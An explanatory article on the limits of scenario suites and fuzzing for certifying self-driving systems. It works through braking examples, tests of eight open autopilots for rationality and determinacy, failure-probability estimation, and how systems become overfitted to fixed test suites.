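# Why fixed scenario suites and fuzzing do not by themselves certify a self-driving system

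## What it means to certify a driving system as a whole

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle without a human driver. Developers test these systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and two kinds of test come up again and again in the research literature. For a scenario suite, the tester draws up a list of traffic situations with pass criteria and fixes it before the test. In fuzzing, a program keeps mutating the inputs and uses feedback from each run to choose the next. Both turn up real faults. To certify a system is to do something else, namely to give evidence, at a stated confidence, that it fails less often than a stated limit in the conditions its developers built it for. (Legal approval, the decision of an authority to let a vehicle onto the road, is a separate matter.)

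A self-driving system can pass every scenario in a suite and go through a long fuzzing campaign without failing while its failure rate remains unknown, partly because of how the system is built.

### The parts and the loop

*A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the modular design as a pipeline of separate components between the sensors and the steering, throttle and brakes. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into commands. Some developers replace most of this with a single neural network that turns sensor readings into driving commands, which is called end-to-end driving. Both designs have a driving policy, the programmed or learned rule by which the system turns what it senses into steering, braking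 and acceleration. Testers use the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle the system drives.

In driving, unlike in labelling photographs, each output changes the next input. If the ego vehicle drifts 20 cm to the left, the next camera image comes from 20 cm further left. If it slows down, a waiting pedestrian may decide to cross. A closed-loop test keeps this dependence, while an open-loop test removes it. In an open-loop test, the tester plays back recorded data, scores the system's plan, often against what a human driver did, and moves on to the next recording whatever the plan was. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests as scoring a policy in situations that an expert driver reached, and closed-loop tests as scoring it in situations that the policy itself brought about. Only a closed-loop test allows errors to build up and lets a tester watch the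 system recover from one, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests of driving networks both on single images and in a closed loop with a simulated car. In every scenario where the results disagreed, the image test was more optimistic. In one such scenario, the network's errors on the images were acceptably small, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), reports that large errors on images always led to severe safety violations in the closed loop. But many closed-loop violations did not show up in the image test, so passing that test was much less informative than failing it.

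Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both ways. For seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score, and the planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. Eight planners had a score from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks for collisions and leaving the road. For these, the rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, although one planner fell from third place to fifth. Seven or eight planners are a small sample, and even a correct ranking would not give any planner's failure rate. NAVSIM's second version adds camera views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but,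 as *LaWanle* (2026) notes, a model in that test never receives a view that its own plan produced.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Testing one component in a closed loop is not enough either. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. Its planner starts to brake at 30 m, which leaves a margin of 5 m, and the planner's designers assumed instant detection. But the detector's output is 0.4 seconds old, and the car covers 8 m in that time. When the planner's input shows 30 m, the lorry is 22 m away. The car starts to brake 3 m too late to stop and hits the lorry at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

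Each part could have passed its own test. A common way to test a detector is to compare its output for each recorded frame with the correct labels for that frame, so the delay does not affect the score. A planner's test can use exact, current positions from a simulator, and in that test the car stops 5 m short every time. At 10 m/s the delay uses up only 4 m of that margin, so the assembled car still stops 1 m short. The problem appears only when this detector and this planner run together at speeds above 12.5 m/s, so neither component's test report would normally include it.

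Testers can revise the detector's test to account for delay. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposes a way to convert any single-frame task into one where the algorithm must report the current state of the world at every instant, even if it hasn't finished processing. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to camera-based 3D detection. But testers had to know that delay mattered before they could add it to the score, and the assumptions that cause trouble between components are often unwritten. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues observe in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that flaws in complex systems routinely occur at poorly specified interfaces, and conclude that testing the components separately is insufficient.

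*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) documents a case much like the invented one, in a simulated run of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo detected a pedestrian and accounted for them in its plan. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and replanned without them. By the time it detected them again, it was too late to avoid the collision. A few missed frames would barely change an average detection score. In the paper's manual analysis, failures often came from a chain of causes rather than a single one.

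Some failures arise within a single component rather than between components. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports track tests of a real car running Apollo. In the most common failure, the planner alternated between yielding to a pedestrian and overtaking them. A good test of the planner alone might have caught that. A whole-system test, in which sensing, perception, planning and control run together and the vehicle's actions change what it senses next, can expose both kinds of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler reason to test the whole system, which is that a requirement such as "do not collide with pedestrians" concerns both the vehicle and the pedestrians, so one has to test them together.

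### Scenarios, oracles and the operational design domain

A whole-system test runs in a scenario, which consists of a road layout, starting conditions and the behaviour of other road users over a short period. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced three levels of detail for scenarios that much of the field has adopted. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values and optionally a probability distribution over that range. A concrete scenario fixes the value of every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be run.

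*SceML* (2021) gives a small example:

| Level | Right turn at an intersection |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle turns right while a bike crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, ego speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bike speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, ego speed 1.3 m/s, bike speed 1.0 m/s |

Sampling those three short ranges in steps of 0.1 gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, even without weather, parked cars or a second cyclist.

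A "concrete" scenario can mean either the specification before a run, which fixes the starting scene but leaves open which system will drive, or the complete sequence of scenes after the run. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this ambiguity in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. A test list can only contain specifications. Two driving systems, or two versions of one system, can start from the same specification and end up in quite different traffic, because each one's actions affect what happens next.

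To turn a scenario into a test, someone must also supply an oracle, the rule that decides what counts as passing. The oracle may check only for collisions or also for traffic violations, and the choice can change the result considerably. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a test can give the wrong result. A false rejection occurs when the test puts the ego vehicle in a position that no driver could handle with its brakes and engine, such as when another car cuts across its path at the last moment. A false acceptance occurs when the criteria are too loose. In the paper's example, a car passes after approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without changing speed, but a car that ignores traffic lights would also pass.

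The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developers mean the system to drive. It limits what certification has to cover, so certifying a motorway system does not require evidence of how it behaves in a car park. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats the domain as a scenario space of its own, larger than any single functional scenario. Certification also needs the domain because a failure rate is meaningful only over a specified set of conditions.

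### Verification, falsification and estimation

Given a system, an oracle and a domain, a tester might want to know whether the system can ever fail, whether a failure can be found, or how often the system will fail. These three tasks are usually called verification, falsification and estimation. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) uses them to sort existing methods.

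In verification, the analyst looks for either a proof that no run can violate the specification or a counterexample, which requires a mathematical model of the system's internals. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that this can scale, because a car mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions, and exhaustive verification of such systems is largely undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Falsification needs no such model. The tester feeds in disturbances, watches the output and searches for any run that violates the specification. Finding one shows that the system can fail, but if the search finds nothing, either there are no failures or the search missed them.

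For estimation one needs a number, and O'Kelly and colleagues define it as

p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

- X is one complete draw of everything the test can vary, such as the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the way the other drivers behave.
- P₀ is the base distribution, a probability model of the situations the vehicle will meet in ordinary operation. It makes common situations common in the test and rare ones rare.
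- f(X) is a safety measure for the run that follows from X, with low values for dangerous runs.
- γ (gamma) is the threshold at or below which a run counts as a dangerous event.

So p, the failure probability, is the chance that a situation drawn from ordinary traffic ends in a dangerous event.

In their main example, f(X) is the shortest time to collision with any other vehicle at any moment in the run. The time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their heading and speed. A gap of 20 m that closes at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds. They simulated about 2 km of the I-80 motorway in California, with the ego vehicle and five others whose driving style they had learned from recordings of real traffic. For a policy that drove mainly by lidar, 1.3 million runs gave p ≈ 0.0000124 at γ = 0.14 seconds and p ≈ 0.00186 at γ = 0.20 seconds.

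Changing the definition of failure by 0.06 seconds changed the estimated failure probability by a factor of 150, so such a probability means little without its definition of failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, so the value stays above zero even when two cars touch. Two of their published videos show runs with the same minimum value, 0.23 seconds, but only one is a crash. Their p is therefore the rate of very close encounters, some of which are crashes.

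### Why a certificate needs a rate

A proof that the system can never fail would also establish its failure rate, p, as zero. No such proof is possible in road traffic under any plain definition of failure, because a stationary car can be hit from behind and no driving policy avoids every crash that other drivers cause. Sinha and colleagues call the existence of failures trivial to demonstrate in settings such as city driving. If one policy crashes once in every ten thousand runs and another once in every ten million, a verifier has to return "can fail" for both, and a falsifier with enough computing time will find a crash for both. Only an estimate of p shows the thousandfold difference between them, which is what a regulator or a passenger would want to know.

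Some advocates of verification reply by changing the specification to say that the system must never cause a crash for which it is to blame. O'Kelly and colleagues object that nobody can completely characterise blame. In their example, a car runs a red light, harming no one, to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and it is unclear whether that is correct driving. The objection seems sound, but a rough rule of blame might still be useful. The larger difficulty for certification is that a car can be in many crashes without being to blame for them.

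Corso and colleagues allow a system to be called safe either if its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold or if nobody has found a failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. It is hard to judge whether exploration is adequate without some idea of how likely the unexplored disturbances are, so the second criterion also relies on the base distribution. Corso and colleagues also describe failure probability estimation as important for acceptance and certification.

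Estimation addresses the right question, but it has a weakness that verification lacks. The estimate of p is only as good as P₀, a model of how people drive that may be wrong or go out of date. O'Kelly and colleagues concede this, and grant that formally verified components offer some protection when traffic changes. Estimating a very small p also takes an enormous number of runs, or special sampling methods to reduce that number.

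### What suites and fuzzers were built for

Engineers wrote scenario suites to check requirements. Menzel and colleagues place scenarios within the development process of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In that process, engineers derive a requirement from a hazard analysis, then use a concrete scenario with an expected behaviour to test whether the system meets it. Because every value in the scenario is fixed, they can repeat the test after each software change. Consumer crash-test programmes such as Euro NCAP also use fixed lists. O'Kelly and colleagues credit that approach with success for airbags and seat belts but judge it less effective for complex software. A suite normally contains no P₀, so every scenario counts equally, whether it occurs in traffic every day or once in a decade.

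Fuzzing comes from general software testing, where the aim is to make a program crash so that someone can fix it. Applied to driving, it is a form of falsification. The fuzzer alters weather, positions or the behaviour of other road users and steers towards runs that look dangerous, which helps engineers find bugs on a fixed budget. It over-samples dangerous runs by design, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that simulation-based falsification does not account for how likely an event is. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe one, and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored.

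## What passing a listed scenario implies about the scenarios in between

A vehicle in traffic will almost never meet a listed scenario exactly. If the list specifies a 30 m gap, the gap on the road might be 28.7 m or 31.4 m, with the other car going a little faster or slower. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so a suite supports a claim about road driving only if passing the listed scenarios is good evidence of how the system behaves in the scenarios between them.

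### A cut-in suite, step by step

Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle on a motorway. The scenario's three parameters are the ego vehicle's speed, the gap between the two cars at the cut-in, and the slower car's speed.

1. Choose a range for each parameter, say 20–30 m/s for the ego vehicle, 30–50 m for the gap and 15–20 m/s for the other car.
2. Pick concrete points. The lowest, middle and highest value of each parameter give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scenarios.
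3. Run them in simulation.
4. Apply the oracle, which in this case fails a run if the cars touch. Suppose all 27 pass.
5. Infer that the ego vehicle handles cut-ins safely everywhere within the three ranges.

The first four steps give facts about 27 runs. Step 5 needs an assumption about the system, because nobody has tested the scenarios in between, such as a gap of 35 m.

The usual assumption is that hard cases vouch for easy ones. In the hardest of the 27 scenarios, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the other car at 15 m/s, and the gap is 30 m. Every other combination in the ranges has a larger gap, a lower closing speed or both. Simple physics supports the assumption. If the ego vehicle reacts after half a second and then brakes at b m/s², the gap it needs is

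0.5 Δv + Δv² / 2b

where Δv is the closing speed. With Δv = 15 m/s and b = 6 m/s² that comes to 26.3 m, which fits into 30 m. A car that always braked at 6 m/s² would indeed pass everywhere in the box.

But suppose the planner has two braking profiles, selects one at the moment of the cut-in and keeps to it. It first calculates the deceleration it needs to avoid contact. If the answer is above 4.5 m/s², it brakes at 6 m/s², and otherwise it brakes gently at 3.5 m/s². Somebody has set these numbers badly, since a planner that needs 4 m/s² gets only 3.5. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, the results are:

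| Gap | Deceleration needed | Deceleration applied | Gap used up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 26.3 m | Pass |
| 35 m | 4.1 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | all 35 m | Crash at about 20 km/h |
| 40 m | 3.46 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 39.6 m | Pass |

All 27 listed scenarios still pass. The failures occupy about 0.7% of the box, and 27 points placed at random would also miss them more than 80% of the time. A finer grid would catch this fault, but no spacing is guaranteed to catch every fault unless the tester knows something about how the system's behaviour changes between points.

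### Rationality and determinacy

Li and colleagues argue that most methods for testing driving systems rely on two assumptions, usually unstated, that come from testing ordinary software and hardware. They call the software that drives the vehicle the "autopilot".

An autopilot is rational, in their sense, if passing a harder case implies passing the easier ones. Case A is at least as hard as case B if every manoeuvre that is safe in A would also be safe in B. Any braking that avoids contact from a 30 m gap also avoids it from 35 m, so the 30 m case is harder, and the planner with two profiles is not rational. The definition doesn't rank some pairs, such as a 40 m gap with a closing speed of 15 m/s and a 30 m gap with a closing speed of 12 m/s, because each has difficulties that the other lacks. So even for a rational system, passing one hardest case may not imply passing all the others.

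The other assumption is determinacy, which means that if a vehicle passes a test from one starting state, it would also pass a test started from any state it visits along the way. A ten-second run goes through hundreds of intermediate positions and speeds, and a tester who counts those as covered is assuming determinacy. A deterministic program, which always gives the same run from the same start, can still lack determinacy.

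### The tests of eight autopilots

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four are modular (Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) and four are end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). The four scenarios were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. In all but the traffic-light scenario, the ego vehicle had to give way to a car arriving on another road or lane. All four scenarios also had a stationary vehicle further along the ego vehicle's route.

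The ego vehicle can wait or go. Waiting is safe if it can stop before the point where the routes meet. In the simplest version of the calculation, going is safe if

x_a ≥ v_l · T and x_f ≥ B

- x_a is the arriving car's distance from the meeting point, and v_l is the speed limit on its road.
- T is the time the ego vehicle needs to accelerate to the meeting point.
- x_f is the free distance beyond the meeting point.
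- B is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from the speed it has reached by then.

The smallest x_a and x_f that satisfy both conditions are the hardest case in which going is still safe. A rational autopilot that succeeds there also succeeds at all larger values. The testers varied both distances around that pair and looked for places where the autopilot passed a case but failed an easier one.

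| Autopilot | Rational | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | No | No | No |
| Autoware | No violation found | No | No |
| CARLA | No violation found | No | No |
| LGSVL | No violation found | Yes | No |
| InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser, LMDrive | No | No | No |

Five of the eight were not rational, seven were not determinate in braking, and none was determinate in acceleration. The three without a rationality violation are not necessarily safer, because an autopilot that fails every case of a scenario cannot violate rationality there. Autoware did not complete a lane change from any of its four starting states, and LGSVL's autopilot failed on safety at traffic lights from all four of its own.

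The end-to-end autopilots and Apollo sometimes crashed or broke a rule in a case easier than one they had already passed. In the scenario types where this happened, such failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of cases for the end-to-end autopilots and 3.9% for Apollo's lane changes. The test grid concentrates on difficult situations, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen in traffic.

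*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) prints the verdict for each case of the modular autopilots, and some of the patterns closely resemble the invented cut-in. In one lane change at 5 m/s, the hardest safe case had the arriving car 119.6 m behind and 6.1 m free ahead. With the arriving car at least 160 m behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when it had 35 m free ahead. Its software failed at 30 m and at every tested distance from 40 m to 160 m, then succeeded again at 165 m. A suite that listed only 35 m and 200 m would have recorded two passes and missed failures at eight of the eleven distances tested in between.

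Apollo also crashed in some merges from a standstill. With the arriving car 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when it had 5 to 30 m free ahead and waited when it had 35 to 85 m. With 90 m or more, it started to move just as the other car reached the merging point, and hit that car in the side. Apollo crashed with more free road than it had in the safe merges, which fits the definition of an irrational failure. However, the later summary of the eight autopilots lists no such failures for Apollo's merges and seems to count these crashes as errors at the boundary between waiting and going.

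One weakness of the modular tests is that an autopilot also drove the arriving car, so some of the odd patterns come from the interaction between the two cars. When Apollo approached the merge at 15 m/s, it went first if the other car was 65 to 80 m away but mostly waited if the other car was 90 to 150 m away. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arriving car, which had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past when it was farther away, but had to stop when it was closer, letting Apollo go. A scenario suite has the same problem whenever the other vehicles react.

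An end-to-end autopilot's result can vary between runs of the same scenario. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran every case five times, because the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data for the same state of the world. Five runs of one InterFuser merge gave four different verdicts, including both safe merges and crashes. Several of the failures they call abnormal, because harder neighbouring cases had passed, occurred in only one run out of five. If the true failure rate were one in five at two neighbouring points, the system would still pass all five runs at a given one of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Chance may therefore explain some of the results in which a system passed a harder case but failed an easier one. However, a system with this much randomness can also pass a listed scenario and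 then fail it on the next run.

In the modular tests, the researchers removed what randomness they could by fixing seeds, turning off Apollo's multithreading option and changing how Autoware schedules its modules. They also passed object positions straight from the simulator to Apollo and Autoware, so the results cover planning and control without camera or lidar errors. In practice, those errors would probably make neighbouring cases differ more.

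### Why a car can stop from 30 m/s and fail from 27.5 m/s

When a car brakes at a constant rate, its behaviour from any point onwards depends only on its current speed. If S(v, x) is the speed left after braking from speed v over distance x, then

S(v, x₁ + x₂) = S(S(v, x₁), x₂)

Braking over the whole distance gives the same final speed as braking over the first part and then starting afresh for the second. This is determinacy applied to braking, and it fails when the deceleration also depends on how long the car has been braking. Apollo's deceleration starts at zero and rises at no more than 4 m/s³ to a maximum of 6 m/s², so the car takes at least 1.5 seconds to reach full braking.

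In Li and colleagues' figures, Apollo needs 50.0 m to stop from 20 m/s. It slows to 15 m/s with 20.4 m left, when it is already braking hard. If a new test starts at 15 m/s with an obstacle 20.4 m ahead, the deceleration has to build up from zero, so Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop. It hits the obstacle, even though it had the same speed and remaining distance partway through the successful stop.

At motorway speed the difference is larger. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s needs more distance to stop than a car that started braking at 30 m/s and has slowed to 27.5 m/s. The extra distance is 26.0 m with Apollo and 22.1 m with Autoware. A tester who assumed that the stop from 30 m/s also covered stops from lower speeds would underestimate the stopping distance from 27.5 m/s by several car lengths.

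Part of this gap arises because a concrete scenario usually fixes only positions and speeds, so two situations with the same description can end differently. If the description also included the current deceleration, a new test could start with the brakes already on, and the two runs might agree. This dependence on earlier braking is not necessarily a design error, because real brakes take time to build up force and gradual braking is more comfortable for passengers.

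The same thing happens in acceleration, with a collision as the result. The example involves CARLA's built-in autopilot at an intersection with yield signs.

1. The ego vehicle starts 11.05 m before the meeting point at 5.0 m/s. The arriving car is 27.6 m away and a stationary vehicle stands 12.6 m beyond. This is one of the hardest cases in which going is safe.
2. The ego vehicle accelerates, clears the intersection and stops behind the stationary vehicle, so it passes.
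3. About half a second into that run, it has covered 2.7 m and is travelling at 6.3 m/s, and the arriving car is 20.75 m away.
4. The testers start a new run from exactly that state. The autopilot now accelerates more gently, takes longer to cross and collides with the arriving car inside the intersection.

The system would pass this intersection in a suite that contained only the first start. The second start is just as realistic, because a car in traffic can be in that position at 6.3 m/s without the preceding half second of acceleration.

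### Scripted scenarios that lose their conflict

Suites also have to work across software versions, as the driving policy changes. A listed scenario can then stop testing anything, even though its name and pass criteria stay the same.

Suppose the slower car in the cut-in suite is scripted to change lanes 4 seconds into the run, whatever the ego vehicle does. With the old software, the ego vehicle holds 30 m/s and is 30 m behind at that moment, so it needs to brake at 5 m/s². The new version slows to 27 m/s at the start. After 4 seconds it is 12 m further back, so the gap is 42 m, the closing speed is 12 m/s, and it needs to brake at only 2 m/s². If it had slowed to 15 m/s, it would never have had to respond to the cut-in. All three runs pass, but only the first is much of a test of hard braking. The new version could therefore be worse at hard braking than the old one without any change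 in the suite's results.

Easing off early may well be good driving, and a pass for that reason is legitimate. But the tester no longer has evidence of what happens when a car cuts in 30 m ahead, which the suite provided for the old version.

Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego vehicle could satisfy the test without changing its initial speed. They work out how easily this happens at a merge. Suppose two cars approach at constant speeds, and a collision requires both to be within a distance d of the merging point at once. It can then happen only if

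|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

where x is each car's starting distance and v its speed, for the ego vehicle (e) and the arriving car (a). At equal speeds and with d = 5 m, a difference of more than 10 m in starting distance means that an ego vehicle that ignored the other car completely would still pass. A slightly different approach speed is often enough to produce that difference.

A script can trigger an event when the ego vehicle reaches a certain point instead of at a fixed time. This helps only in part, because the trigger fixes the distance at which the event begins, but the danger also depends on the ego vehicle's speed. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that runs driving systems along set routes, uses such triggers. Li and colleagues describe one of its scenarios, in which a bicycle starts to cross at 10 m/s once the ego vehicle comes within 13 m plus the sideways distance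 between the bicycle and the ego vehicle's lane. If that sideways distance is 4 m, the bicycle reaches the middle of the lane in 0.4 seconds and is clear of it within a second. InterFuser's top speed was 5.0 m/s, so it would need more than three seconds to reach the bicycle's path. On those figures, it would avoid a collision even if it didn't react to the cyclist at all.

A tester can go further and make the scripted vehicles react to the ego vehicle so that the conflict always forms, but the scripted vehicles may then cause crashes. Li and colleagues prefer short scenarios in which the ego vehicle must give way and the others only have to obey traffic rules, with distances set so that the ego vehicle fails if it does nothing. That is a sound rule for writing a suite. To keep the suite valid after a software change, the tester also has to log how much braking each run required, because a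 change in the ego vehicle's driving policy can alter its approach before the conflict begins.

### Designing the system so that a few tests cover many

Li and colleagues propose to remedy this by building autopilots that satisfy the assumptions. If an autopilot is rational and determinate, and its braking and acceleration are monotonic, a tester can divide the test space into regions and run a few cases for each. Monotonic means that a car that starts faster is never slower after braking over the same distance, and never arrives later or slower after accelerating over the same distance.

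Each property reduces the number of tests needed. Rationality lets one test of the hardest case cover all larger values of x_a and x_f. Determinacy lets the tester start only from the greatest distance at which a manoeuvre begins, since that run passes through the closer states. Monotonicity lets tests at a few starting speeds cover the speeds between them.

Apollo's published acceleration figures can illustrate the last part, although Apollo does not meet the other conditions. It covers 40 m in 3.2 seconds from a starting speed of 10 m/s, reaching 15.0 m/s, and in 2.4 seconds from 15 m/s, reaching 18.3 m/s. An arriving car at 80 km/h covers about 71 m in 3.2 seconds. So going is safe for every starting speed from 10 to 15 m/s if the arriving car is at least 71 m away, a limit set by the slower start, and there is room to stop from 18.3 m/s, a limit set by the faster start. This is cautious,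 because a car starting at 15 m/s needs the arriving car to be only about 53 m away, and the cases between 53 and 71 m stay uncovered. Dividing the speed range more finely shrinks the uncovered range, and the tester can calculate how much is left.

This would repair step 5 of the suite procedure, at least for one conflict at a time, on well-marked roads, with other drivers who obey the rules. Someone would also have to prove that the autopilot is rational and determinate. Finite testing can refute either property but cannot prove it, so the proof has to come from the design.

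This looks feasible for determinate braking in a modular system. The developer can compute each step from the current state by one fixed rule, and include the current deceleration in the state if braking has to build up gradually. Rational decisions are harder, but if the planner works with explicit distances and speeds, an engineer can at least apply a rule to them, such as "if it is safe to go at 90 m, go at 100 m".

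Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design for end-to-end policies, and their tests give some support to that doubt. For three of the four end-to-end autopilots, the network outputs a trajectory and a conventional feedback controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. A developer could redesign that controller for more regular braking. MILE's network outputs the commands directly, so it has no such controller to redesign. In both designs, the choice between waiting and going is still made inside the network, which works from sensor data. A larger gap changes many pixel values in no simple order, so it is not obvious where a developer would impose the rule.

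InterFuser comes closest to testing a partial remedy, a separate module that uses an explicit model of nearby vehicles and their possible movements to adjust the speed of the network's proposed trajectory. InterFuser still failed in cases easier than ones it had passed, in 1.7% of merging cases and 3.8% of lane changes, though some of those failures may be chance. LMDrive, which uses a large language model, merged ahead of a single car 35 m away but waited when the testers added a second car at 45 m. The second car was behind the first and should not have affected the decision. One unsuccessful module does not rule out better ones, but a developer who wants to partition the test space for a learned policy would first need evidence that the policy's results follow the ordering of cases by difficulty.

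Inferring the safety of a region from a few fixed points requires the autopilot to be rational and determinate. A failure probability can be estimated without those properties by drawing situations at random from the base distribution, because irrational failures then enter the estimate in proportion to how often traffic leads to them. The difficulty with this method is the number of runs it requires. Li and colleagues therefore go further than their argument supports when they conclude that adequate safety guarantees seem impossible without rational and determinate autopilots.

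### From research autopilots to commercial systems

None of the eight is a commercial system. The modular tests used Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, CARLA 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3, two of which are built to drive simulated vehicles. The end-to-end autopilots had top speeds between 4.0 and 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h), and Li and colleagues warn that low speeds can hide design flaws. Apollo is the closest to a product because Baidu develops it, but testing one open version in simulation does not show how Baidu's own vehicles would perform. Applying any of the failure percentages to a robotaxi would be wrong.

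Passing the listed scenarios is little evidence that a commercial system will handle the ones in between, however good its software is, until its developer gives a reason to expect regular behaviour there. Some of the mechanisms that make behaviour irregular are probably present in commercial systems too. Gradual braking is ordinary engineering, and any system that switches between waiting and going has a boundary where small changes in the scenario matter.

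Commercial systems may be more regular than these eight, and a developer can test this with modest effort. The developer can take a hard scenario that the system passes, make it easier in small steps, restart it from states along the successful run, and record every pass that turns into a failure.

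## How systems become fitted to a fixed test suite

The cut-in example assumed that nobody had built the planner with the 27 scenarios in mind. Real developers know the scenarios, run them after each software change and work on whatever fails. After enough rounds, a system can handle these scenarios better than the driving situations they represent, which engineers call overfitting. This can happen because developers design for the test, or because they make many versions and keep the one with the best score, even if nobody looks at the scenarios.

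### Designing for the listed cases

The planner with two braking profiles could easily have come from an honest repair. Suppose it originally braked at 3.5 m/s² in every cut-in. It would have passed 26 of the 27 scenarios and crashed in the hardest one, with the 30 m gap. An engineer reads the log, sees that the car braked too gently there, and adds the harder-braking profile. The planner now passes all 27 scenarios, but it still crashes at a gap of 35 m, as it did before the repair. If the planner had been rational in Li and colleagues' sense, fixing the hardest case would have fixed the easier ones too.

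A system that learns to drive from examples can become fitted to a test suite through its training data. If the data contain the test scenarios, a network can learn a separate response to each one. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) observe in *Fail2Drive* that researchers who use the CARLA simulator typically train their models on the same scenarios they later use to test them.

*PlanT 2.0*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), gives an example of such a response. They built a learned planner that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so its errors cannot come from cameras or lidar. One standard CARLA scenario has a construction site in the ego vehicle's lane, with a warning sign and cones behind it. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the site blocked its own.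 When they removed the cones and left the sign standing in the lane, it did not react. When they started the vehicle unusually close to the site, the planner did not change lanes more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. The rule-based driver that produced the training data had always changed lanes in much the same way.

They also trained a version without any data from Town13, the simulated town that contains the official validation routes. It scored 13.4 on those routes, while the version trained with Town13 data scored 28.6. Some of the difference may be due to the smaller, less varied training set, since Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the data.

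### Picking the best of 100 versions

Suppose a team makes 100 versions of its software, for example by changing settings or retraining a network from different random starting points. Each version has a true pass rate of 90% on scenarios of the kind in the suite. The team runs every version on the same 100 scenarios. Assume also that the versions' errors are independent, so that one version's failure in a scenario makes another's failure there neither more nor less likely.

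A version's score then averages 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Only about one version in 130 scores 97 or more. But with 100 versions, the chance that at least one does is slightly more than half, and the best score averages 96.7.

| Versions tried | Scenarios in the suite | Average score of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 96.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.2% |
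| 100 | 10,000 | 90.7% |

The winning version is only as good as the others and would pass an average of 90 out of 100 new scenarios. Anyone who takes 97% as its pass rate will expect 3 failures per 100 scenarios instead of 10. A larger suite reduces this error, as the last row shows, but only if the extra scenarios are really different from one another.

Selecting among real versions inflates the score less, because they share sensors, training data and most of their code, and so tend to fail in the same scenarios. Suppose the 100 versions behave identically in 80 of the scenarios, passing 72 of them, and differ at random only in the other 20. The best version will almost certainly pass all 20 and score 92, so selection adds 2 points instead of nearly 7.

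*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that current image classification models make very similar predictions, which keeps a shared test set useful for longer. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for other tasks. It probably does for successive versions of one driving system, which are likely to have more in common than classifiers from different research groups.

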